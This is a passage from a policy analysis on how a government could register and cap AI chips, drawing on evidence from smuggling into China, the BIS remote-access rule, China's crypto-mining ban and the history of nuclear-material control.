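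Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports a figure that seems to conflict with this. More than 60 very large data centres, either operating or under construction in July 2026, had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, reportedly 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide. That would imply a total of about 44 million. Growth probably explains part of the gap. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts the growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds a 2.6-fold increase over a single year. At those rates, a stock of 20 million at the end of 2025 would have grown to between 35 and 40 million by the end of July 2026. The 27% may also be inaccurate, because it compares a total that includes unfinished sites with one that excludes them.

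Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Its estimates also leave out smaller manufacturers and don't explicitly account for retired chips. A government that started a register today would therefore not know to within several million how many H100-equivalents it should find, so it could not treat a shortfall against the estimate as proof that someone was hiding chips.

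Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. By Epoch AI's count, their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies have just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. A government with accurate inventories from the five American companies would have a record of most of this computing power, although some of it would be in other countries.

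A register of owners would miss the companies that a ban is mainly aimed at, however. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
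| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

Together they used roughly 6.1 million, or about 30% of a stock of 20 million. The rest served other cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, search, and thousands of smaller users. The authority would need the cloud companies' rental records as well as their inventories to learn who was training what.

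Nearly a quarter of the stock belongs to neither the five large American companies nor Chinese companies, and this part is the hardest to trace. Some belongs to well-known firms such as CoreWeave, but Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of the world's capacity to "Other" owners without breaking them down. Barnett adds two groups that might not cooperate: smugglers and their customers, who leave no formal records, and governments, which may refuse to open military data centres or may stockpile chips before a prohibition begins.

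Even a very thorough register could miss a dangerous number of chips. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Using the lower figure of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, the US share is about 14 million. Missing 1% of that would leave 140,000 unrecorded. Someone who gathered them all in one place could complete a training run at MIRI's prohibition threshold in about two hours. They could not do this with the chips spread over thousands of offices, so an authority would care more about the size of each missing cluster than about the percentage of chips it had failed to find.

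A country that is unsure whether it wants a ban could begin by recording new sales. If total computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, about 60% of the capacity at the end of that year comes from chips bought during it. After two years of such growth, about 85% comes from chips bought since the start. A sales register would therefore gradually cover most of the capacity without any search for older chips. Those older chips would remain unrecorded, and a halt on new sales would stop the register's coverage from growing.

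### The timetable in MIRI's draft

The most detailed plan for finding existing chips is in an appendix to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would start with the largest clusters, because those could break the training limits soonest and are the easiest to find.

Before the rules take effect, authorities should monitor clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, paying particular attention to those above 10,000. They should also prepare secure buildings with tamper-proof cameras and devices that limit how fast data can leave.

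On day 1, every owner of chips above the cap of 16 would have to report them, and officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips. They would begin monitoring all clusters of more than 10,000 chips, most of which could stay where they were and keep running existing models. By day 10 they would have found all clusters above 1,000, mainly from server companies' sales records and interviews with people who build and maintain data centres. By day 100 they would have reached those above 100, and the investigation would extend to start-ups and research organisations. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to a monitored facility, but would still own them and could continue permitted uses. The search for clusters between 16 and 100 would last until the end of the second year, and officials would never register single chips. This search would cover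 the university laboratory with 24 chips, which would probably not be hard to find, because Scher and colleagues expect records of academic purchases to be readily available.

Scher and colleagues expect this order to bring most chips under monitoring quickly, even though most clusters would take much longer. They base this on data on AI supercomputers collected by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, to which they fitted a Pareto distribution, where a few very large items account for much of the total. Such data tends to contain the sites that outsiders can see, so the fit is weakest for the small private clusters that the plan leaves until last.

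The dates closely track how fast a cluster could train a model. The table uses the same assumptions as the cap and covers the draft's limits for new models (10^24 FLOP) and existing ones (10^23 FLOP).

| H100-equivalents | Deadline for finding it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
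| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 73 days |
| 1 | Never | 32 years | 3 years |

If an owner with exactly 1,000 H100-equivalents started an illegal training run on day 1, officials would find the owner just before the run finished. Clusters just under each size boundary could finish well before their deadline. For example, officials have until day 100 to find a cluster of 900, which could train a prohibited new model in 13 days. The deadlines are also too late to enforce the limit on modifying existing models, which a cluster of any listed size could break well before officials had to find it. Early reporting and prior surveillance would close some of these gaps, particularly for clusters above 1,000. Below that size, the plan depends on most owners complying before officials look for them.

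### Which methods work at which size

Scher and colleagues also rate the methods a government could use at home. In the table, "strong" means they rated a method "very useful", and "partial" means "somewhat useful, but can't be relied on". These ratings are judgements that no country has tested in a search for AI chips.

| Method | 10,000 or more | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
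| Sales and supply records | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Inspection | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Interviews and informants | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Satellite and aerial images | Strong | Partial | None | None |
| Electricity data | Partial | None | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Payment or storage for surrendered chips | None | Partial | Strong | Strong |
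| Monitoring of black markets | None | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Sting operations | None | None | Strong | Strong |
| Tracking through firmware | None | None | Partial | Partial |

A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected from a distance because it usually has a big footprint, its own electrical substation and a distinctive heat signature. Anyone who walks inside can tell what it is. At 100 chips, remote detection no longer works, and the remaining methods look more like ordinary criminal investigation, with undercover purchases and surveillance of repair shops and resellers. The strong rating for mandatory reporting at 16 chips seems generous, because the authorities would have few ways to identify owners who chose not to report.

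Inspection has a related limit, because inspectors need a reason to suspect a particular building before they visit it. Sales records can provide that reason if the owner bought the cluster new from an established dealer. They are much less useful if someone assembled it from second-hand cards, which is presumably why their rating drops between 1,000 and 100 chips. An authority could reduce this problem by recording disposals as well as sales, and the draft suggests that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction so that nobody repairs them.

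### What electricity use reveals

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so ten thousand of them draw up to 7 megawatts and sixteen draw up to 11.2 kilowatts. A site also has to power servers, networking and cooling, and Epoch AI says the whole site draws roughly twice as much as its chips. That brings the totals to about 14 megawatts for the large cluster and 22 kilowatts for the small one.

A site that draws 14 megawatts needs a dedicated grid connection, so the electricity company will know who asked for it. A load of 22 kilowatts is about what 18 average American homes use. That might look odd on a domestic bill, but many shops and restaurants use as much, and a utility that reported every such customer would send inspectors too many false alarms. Clusters of 100 and 1,000 H100s draw about 140 kilowatts and 1.4 megawatts, which is within the range of ordinary commercial and industrial buildings.

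Scher and colleagues rate electricity data as only partly reliable for a domestic search, even for the largest sites, but very useful for countries checking on each other. A government searching at home has better evidence from sales records and its powers of inspection. A foreign inspector often has neither, and electricity data is easier to share because it is less sensitive than most intelligence. High consumption also doesn't prove that a site contains chips. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a secret data centre.

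As chips become more efficient, electricity use will become a less useful sign of computing capacity. According to figures in Epoch AI's study of chip users, OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts for 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million two years later. Power per H100-equivalent fell from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1. An authority that searched for chips by power use would have to keep lowering its threshold to find clusters of the same capacity.

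### Chips that report their own location

Location verification would let an authority check where a chip is without visiting it. The usual design relies on the speed of light. The chip holds a unique secret key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed. If the round trip takes two thousandths of a second, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres away, or about 200 if the signal went by fibre. Repeating the test from several servers narrows the area further.

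The measurement gives only a maximum distance. A slow response may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested, so it doesn't prove a violation. A chip that doesn't respond may be switched off, broken or stolen. The method also works only if nobody has extracted the key, and it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

This is still valuable for export controls, because a chip that responds to a server in Dallas within two thousandths of a second is certainly not in China. Enforcing a domestic cluster cap requires much more precise locations. The same response could come from a licensed data centre or a warehouse across town, and it could not show whether 16 chips were in one room or 16 separate offices. An authority could place a sealed server inside each monitored building and require the chips to respond within a hundred-thousandth of a second, which limits them to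 about a kilometre and a half from the server. The chip's own processing time would then have to be very short and predictable. It might be cheaper for inspectors to check serial numbers and for the location system to raise an alarm when a registered chip left the region or stopped responding.

Most chips in use today could not run location checks. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that existing chips lacked the necessary firmware, or built-in software, and that owners could decline to install an update. They propose including location tracking in updates that fix security faults or improve performance, so that owners who refuse it also miss those benefits. They doubt that the protections on current chips would withstand a determined state, and they treat the method as a supplement to other measures. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that would let data-centre owners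 monitor their chips, including their location. Such software helps a company look after its own equipment, but the owners an authority most wants to find are the least likely to turn it on.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days after the bill became law to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The Act would not require US companies to report the location of chips they bought and kept in the country. It would mainly help a domestic register if manufacturers built the function into every chip instead of making a separate export version, because a later Congress could then require domestic owners to use it.

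### How many inspectors a register would need

BIS is the obvious American agency for comparison because it already writes the rules on chips and investigates violations. In the 2024 financial year it had a budget of about $191 million and a little under 600 staff, who covered chips along with other products ranging from machine tools to software. Most of its work concerns cross-border transactions, so a domestic register would add continuing oversight of equipment that stays in the country.

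Monitoring the large sites permanently would take the most people. Keeping one inspector on duty at all hours requires about five employees, allowing for shifts and leave, so keeping two on duty requires ten. At two per site, fifty sites would need 500 people, nearly as many as BIS employed for all its duties. The number of sites is uncertain but could easily exceed fifty. An American stock of 14 million H100-equivalents could fill at most 1,400 clusters of 10,000, and the true number must be far lower because the sites Liang describes average about 200,000 each. If the authority trusted cameras and tamper-proof devices, it would need fewer people on site.

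A few hundred inspectors might be enough to visit every reported small cluster once a year. Suppose that 1% of American capacity, or 140,000 H100-equivalents, is in clusters of 50, and that the owners have reported all of them. That makes 2,800 sites. If a team of two can visit two sites a week, about 60 inspectors could visit every site once a year. If the share is 5%, it would take about 300. Investigating owners who haven't reported would take longer for each cluster found, because many of the leads would be wrong.

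An agency with 1,000 employees would cost a little over $300 million a year at BIS's spending per employee, before any payments for surrendered chips. That is small compared with the spending of the industry it would supervise. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together had $230 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI. Recruiting might be harder than funding, because the agency would need people who can tell training from inference on an unfamiliar cluster, and the companies it inspected would be competing to hire them.

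## How much evasion have chip export controls and crypto-mining bans met?

No country has tested a register or a cap like MIRI's, so the evidence on evasion comes from related policies. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China banned cryptocurrency mining, which also needs specialised chips, in 2021. Both rules changed what large, visible companies did, but smugglers have taken perhaps 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, and Chinese miners have rebuilt much of their industry.

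### Estimates of smuggling into China

Smuggling was still small in 2023. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected only hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly the low thousands, to reach China that year. Its report *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) forecast that a deliberate effort could bring in thousands or tens of thousands a year. The forecast came from simulations that ranged from hundreds of chips a year to hundreds of thousands. The top of that range would be about 4% of the AI chips made worldwide in 2025.

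CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers extrapolated from cases that six news outlets had reported independently. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and used the sellers' claims to calculate a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they call this data patchy and probably unreliable. At the median estimate, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, but the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 40%.

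The most detailed count, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the total in two ways.

The first estimate adds up the known cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Reducing this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then increasing it to allow for undiscovered cases, gives a median of about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell in a year, then adds some for buyers who arrange their own imports, for a total of about 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first.

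The result depends mainly on how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If they had found 80%, the true total would be only a quarter larger than what they found, while at 10% it would be ten times as large. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so the researchers drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The interval may also be a little too narrow, because the two estimates share some cases and so their errors are not independent.

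Trade records provide a way to check the scale of smuggling without relying on reporters or prosecutors. According to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap of more than $3 billion consistent with smuggling. At the prices in the largest American prosecution, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics often differ for other reasons, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but it suggests that the total from known cases is of the right order of magnitude.

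Epoch AI puts the known cases of evasion at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. That implies a lawful supply of about 1.2 million. The table also uses the world stock of 20 million given earlier. World output in 2025 was roughly 12 million, if sales grew about 2.5-fold a year as Epoch AI finds.

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
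| H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Compared with China's lawful supply | 24% | 55% | 133% |
| Share of all AI computing in China | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| Share of world stock | 1.5% | 3% | 8% |
| Smuggled in 2025, as a share of that year's world output | 1.6% | 4% | 11% |

Epoch AI's median for 2025 is about the same as the share in CNAS's 2023 best case for smugglers. The comparison is approximate because CNAS counted chips and Epoch AI counts computing power. Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, building on CNAS's model, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million.

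Whether the controls failed depends on what they were for. CNAS wrote in 2023 that smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what one AI laboratory needs. By that standard they failed completely. The smuggled chips had about three times the computing power of all the H20s that China bought before Washington restricted them in April 2025. If the aim was to keep China well behind, the controls did much better. All the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had computing power comparable to that of one American company, xAI, and less than half of what OpenAI was using. Chinese buyers also got less computing for their money, because smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI.

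An export control that leaks 3% of the world's chips can still succeed if the rival has fewer chips than its competitors. A domestic ban meant to prevent superintelligence would fail with the same leak if any one group collected enough chips to build it.

### From detection to penalty

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known diversions. Prosecutors have so far obtained one guilty plea in the Super Micro case and announced no charges in the Megaspeed case.

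According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, prosecutors trace the scheme to divert servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company, to about October 2023. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, and The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. BIS had stopped shipments to the buyer well before the case became public. A Commerce Department officer inspected the buyer's stock in December 2025, but the indictment alleges that the servers had already gone to China and that the defendants deceived the officer.

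Prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 over a scheme to send AI servers to China. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October. The most serious charge in the indictment carries up to 20 years in prison. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* (UA.News) gives 8 September 2027 as his sentencing date, almost four years after the scheme began. Wally Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro, denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The third man is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which says an independent review found that its current senior managers didn't know about the scheme.

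Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion or more, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000, which would come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, may have been diverted to China. They may also be in storage or in places that Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

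The Commerce Department's monitoring flagged Megaspeed in 2024. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The investigation later became criminal, and the Justice Department took it over. The two departments made it public on 16 November 2026.

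According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found no offence but warned the chief executive and barred her from returning, and investigations continue. Megaspeed says it cooperated, and CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that it has hired an American law firm to count all its processors. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November amid scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former leader, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

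American prosecutors moved faster in a smaller case in Texas, known as Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, five months after the scheme ended. Agents seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the wider operation, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Epoch AI counts 1,776 of the company's chips as having reached China. Hsu's maximum sentence is ten years, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*.

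Sentences can be much shorter than the maximum. In June 2026 a federal court in California gave a Chinese national one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). New cases keep appearing. On 1 October agents arrested the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles over servers worth more than $300 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) says the indictment draws on bank records, emails and a packing list. In Singapore, prosecutors have charged a Chinese national in a case involving 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

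The American government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, but it usually catches people after the chips have gone. Epoch AI argues that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments. Those discoveries help an agency estimate how many chips have been smuggled and deter other smugglers, but they don't bring back the chips. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, more than twice the $55 million annual budget for export enforcement at BIS.

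### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and sending their data over the internet. None of the smuggling estimates includes this computing, because the chips stayed outside China and the practice was generally considered legal.

Renting out computing escaped the rules because export controls apply to things that cross a border or change hands. The provider keeps its chips and sends the customer only results. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, since the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. In October 2023 BIS prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but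 it did not say whether this covered chips whose computing the entity would only rent. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ranks of importers of America's best AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rule in November 2026. It put an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on public display on November 16. The rule was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, scheduled for November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it was published and took effect that day.

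Under the new rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to supply "significant" computing to companies from certain countries. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 758 H100s.

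A cluster of 758 H100s is 47 times MIRI's cap of 16 and, on the assumptions behind that cap, could reach MIRI's prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The BIS rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips for research and modest training runs while restricting the clusters that would produce a leading model. The rule counts data centres together if their operators have linked them to share work, much as MIRI's draft treats connected chips as one cluster.

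The rule makes sellers do much of the checking. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that if a data centre cannot or will not identify its customers, the law presumes the seller knew it needed a licence. Data centres already supplying significant computing to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks diversion is likely, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. Malaysia has announced that its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's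 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale questions whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate a service that a foreign company provides with chips it already owns. BIS had supported a bill to obtain that authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House but has not become law. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already forbade large rentals, which would mean that years of apparently lawful business were illegal. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

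### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Export controls restrict what leaves a country, while China's mining ban aims to stop its own residents from using computing hardware for a particular purpose. Miners of Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, use machines to guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds a valid answer first receives new bitcoins. Most miners use chips that can do only this calculation. The hash rate, or number of guesses per second, measures how much computing they are doing.

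In May 2021 a committee of China's State Council, or cabinet, called for a crackdown on crypto mining, and several provinces closed mines over the following weeks. In September the national planning agency and other authorities banned new mines and told local governments to phase out existing ones. The government's motives included concerns about financial risk and electricity use.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research institute at the University of Cambridge, estimated China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining:

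| Month | China's share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | About 75% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

The ban did reduce mining at first. The worldwide hash rate fell by about half between May and early July 2021, which could hardly have happened if Chinese miners had only changed what they reported. The hash rate recovered by the end of the year, largely because miners moved their machines to other countries or bought new ones there. The United States overtook China as the largest mining country.

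The fall to zero and the sudden return to 22% are much less believable. Cambridge's data came from a few mining pools, through which miners combine their computing and share the rewards. These pools represented well under half of the world's hash rate, and they located miners by internet address, which does not reliably show where a machine is. The Cambridge researchers thought many Chinese miners had probably continued in secret through the summer and stopped hiding once they felt safer. If so, the ban removed a large part of the industry but never all of it, and there may have been no abrupt rebound in September.

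Cambridge's map ends in January 2022. Its 2025 industry survey covered 49 mining firms, most of them operating in North America, so it provides little information about China. Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, estimated China's share of Bitcoin mining at about 14% at the end of October 2025, making it the third-largest mining country. The analytics company CryptoQuant estimated 15 to 20%. Because these estimates use different methods, the difference between Cambridge's 21% and Hashrate Index's 14% is not reliable evidence of a decline.

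China's share of mining also doesn't reflect growth in the world hash rate, which rose from roughly 160 quintillion guesses a second in April 2021 to 1,100 quintillion in October 2025. China's portion may therefore have grown from about 74 quintillion just before the ban to about 154 quintillion four years after it. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so the number of machines or the power they use need not have doubled.

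Enforcement was severe in some cases. In 2023 a court sentenced the former Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. The abuse included supporting a crypto-mining company. But local governments with spare electricity had reasons to tolerate miners, and a rising bitcoin price made mining more profitable.

Kuwait, which also forbids mining, used electricity data to find miners. During a power shortage in spring 2025, its electricity ministry identified about 100 homes in the Al-Wafrah area as suspected mining sites, some using up to 20 times as much power as an ordinary home. The authorities raided properties there, and the ministry said the area's electricity consumption fell by 55% within a week. The method worked because the miners were using industrial amounts of power in houses. The power use of sixteen H100s would also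 be unusual for a house, but not for a shop or office.

### China's instructions not to buy Nvidia chips

China has also restricted AI chips directly, although the aim was to support domestic chipmakers and reduce dependence on American ones. Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 to China in July 2025. Within weeks, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, which the company denied, and began discouraging Chinese companies from buying it. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

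Officials enforced the policy mostly through private instructions to a few large companies, all of which depend on the government's goodwill, and supported it with inspections. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that customs officers were checking semiconductor shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips, at first to make sure companies had stopped ordering the discouraged models and later to find smuggled chips as well. In November Reuters reported that data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete would have to remove any foreign chips already installed.

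Large companies seem to have obeyed when the Chinese government discouraged them from buying H20 chips. Epoch AI notes that H20 sales did not resume after Washington lifted its restrictions. The return of legal H20s seemed at first to reduce demand for smuggled chips, but Epoch AI does not know whether the illegal market recovered after the Chinese government discouraged legal purchases.

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the American rule of January 2026 on the H200 could permit sales of up to a million chips. Reuters reported that Chinese customs at first refused to admit the H200, but that later in January the government gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval to buy more than 400,000 between them. In effect, the policy changed from general refusal to permission for particular buyers. In April Epoch AI still considered the effect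 on lawful shipments uncertain.

This is good evidence that a state can quickly make its largest companies stop buying a valuable chip. But Chinese firms could buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, rent computing abroad, and keep the Nvidia chips they already had. Companies would have no such substitutes under a ban meant to slow AI.

### What carries over to a domestic ban

A domestic authority would have powers that BIS lacks in China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the United States has restricted, so dealers can advertise them and journalists can count the dealers. Under a domestic ban, the police could question buyers, search buildings and seize chips, and illegal sellers could not advertise openly. The market would probably be smaller but harder for outsiders to measure.

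The authority could also inspect registered chips at random, as CNAS proposed for exported ones in 2023. Suppose that N chips out of a stock of S are missing from where the register places them. One random inspection fails to discover this with probability 1 − N/S, and n inspections all fail with probability (1 − N/S)^n. To have a probability p of finding at least one missing chip, the authority therefore needs

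n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

In CNAS's example, 10,000 of a million chips are missing, and inspectors would need to check only 229 at random for a 90% chance of detection. If 10,000 were missing from an American stock of 14 million, they would need about 3,200 inspections, which is still manageable. But they would have to check about 2 million to detect 16 missing chips, the number allowed under MIRI's cap. Random inspection can therefore show that no one has diverted a large cluster, but it cannot enforce a low cap. It also misses chips that never entered the register, and it works only if inspectors can trust what they see, which the Super Micro case puts in doubt.

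BIS tries to keep chips from leaving the United States, but a country with a ban that other countries did not join would have to keep chips from coming in, as countries had to do with CFCs. Its customs officers would have to look for a few expensive boxes among all the computer equipment that lawfully crosses the border every day. Resale prices in China, up to twice the manufacturer's, suggest that the profit from smuggling could be large.

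China's mining ban is a better guide to how small owners of AI chips would respond to a ban than to how large ones would. Most of America's AI chips belong to a handful of companies with shareholders, lawyers and large data centers, and these companies would probably comply, as ByteDance and Alibaba did. Smaller owners have more in common with the miners who stayed in China. But mining is unusually easy to continue in secret. A single machine earns money from its first day, needs little communication with other machines, and has no customers who might report it. Someone training an illegal AI model would need many chips working together for weeks, skilled staff, and a way to profit from the model without revealing it. Mining is easier to identify during an inspection, though, because a mining machine can only mine, whereas an AI chip might be running weather forecasts, so the inspector would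 have to examine the computation itself.

A ban on possession would not stop an American company from renting 100,000 chips in another country, just as shipment controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia. Congress could separately forbid American customers to rent chips abroad, and this would be easier to enforce than BIS's controls because the customers would be within reach of American courts. The United States could also threaten to cut off the supply of American chips to foreign data centres that accepted these customers, but only while it still exported chips that it had banned at home.

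## What does the control of nuclear material show?

Governments have controlled plutonium and enriched uranium since the 1940s, so this case shows how controls change over decades. American export controls on AI chips are only four years old, and China's cryptocurrency-mining ban is five. The United States began with something close to a ban on private possession of nuclear material and replaced it with licences after 18 years. Internationally, inspections and export controls are meant to stop countries from turning civilian material into weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and experts disagree about how much the controls have limited that number.

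### The American monopoly

The U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Act gave ownership of all fissionable material in the country to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Fissionable material meant plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else the Commission found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. Private owners received compensation. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became illegal to possess or transfer the material without the Commission's authorisation, or to import or export it privately.

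A university or hospital could still hold material that it did not own. The Commission had to distribute enough for widespread independent research, and it could supply material for medical therapy. But it could never let one applicant have enough for a bomb, and it had to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used the material for an undeclared purpose. A government that followed this model with AI chips could take ownership of the 24 H100s in the university laboratory described earlier, pay for them, and lend some or all of them back with conditions.

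The Act treated production plants similarly. The Commission owned them, and companies ran them under contract and frequent inspection. Research facilities were exempt if they were too slow to make enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". This exemption is probably the closest legal precedent for the 16-chip cap in MIRI's draft treaty, because both combine a rate of output with the time needed to reach a dangerous total.

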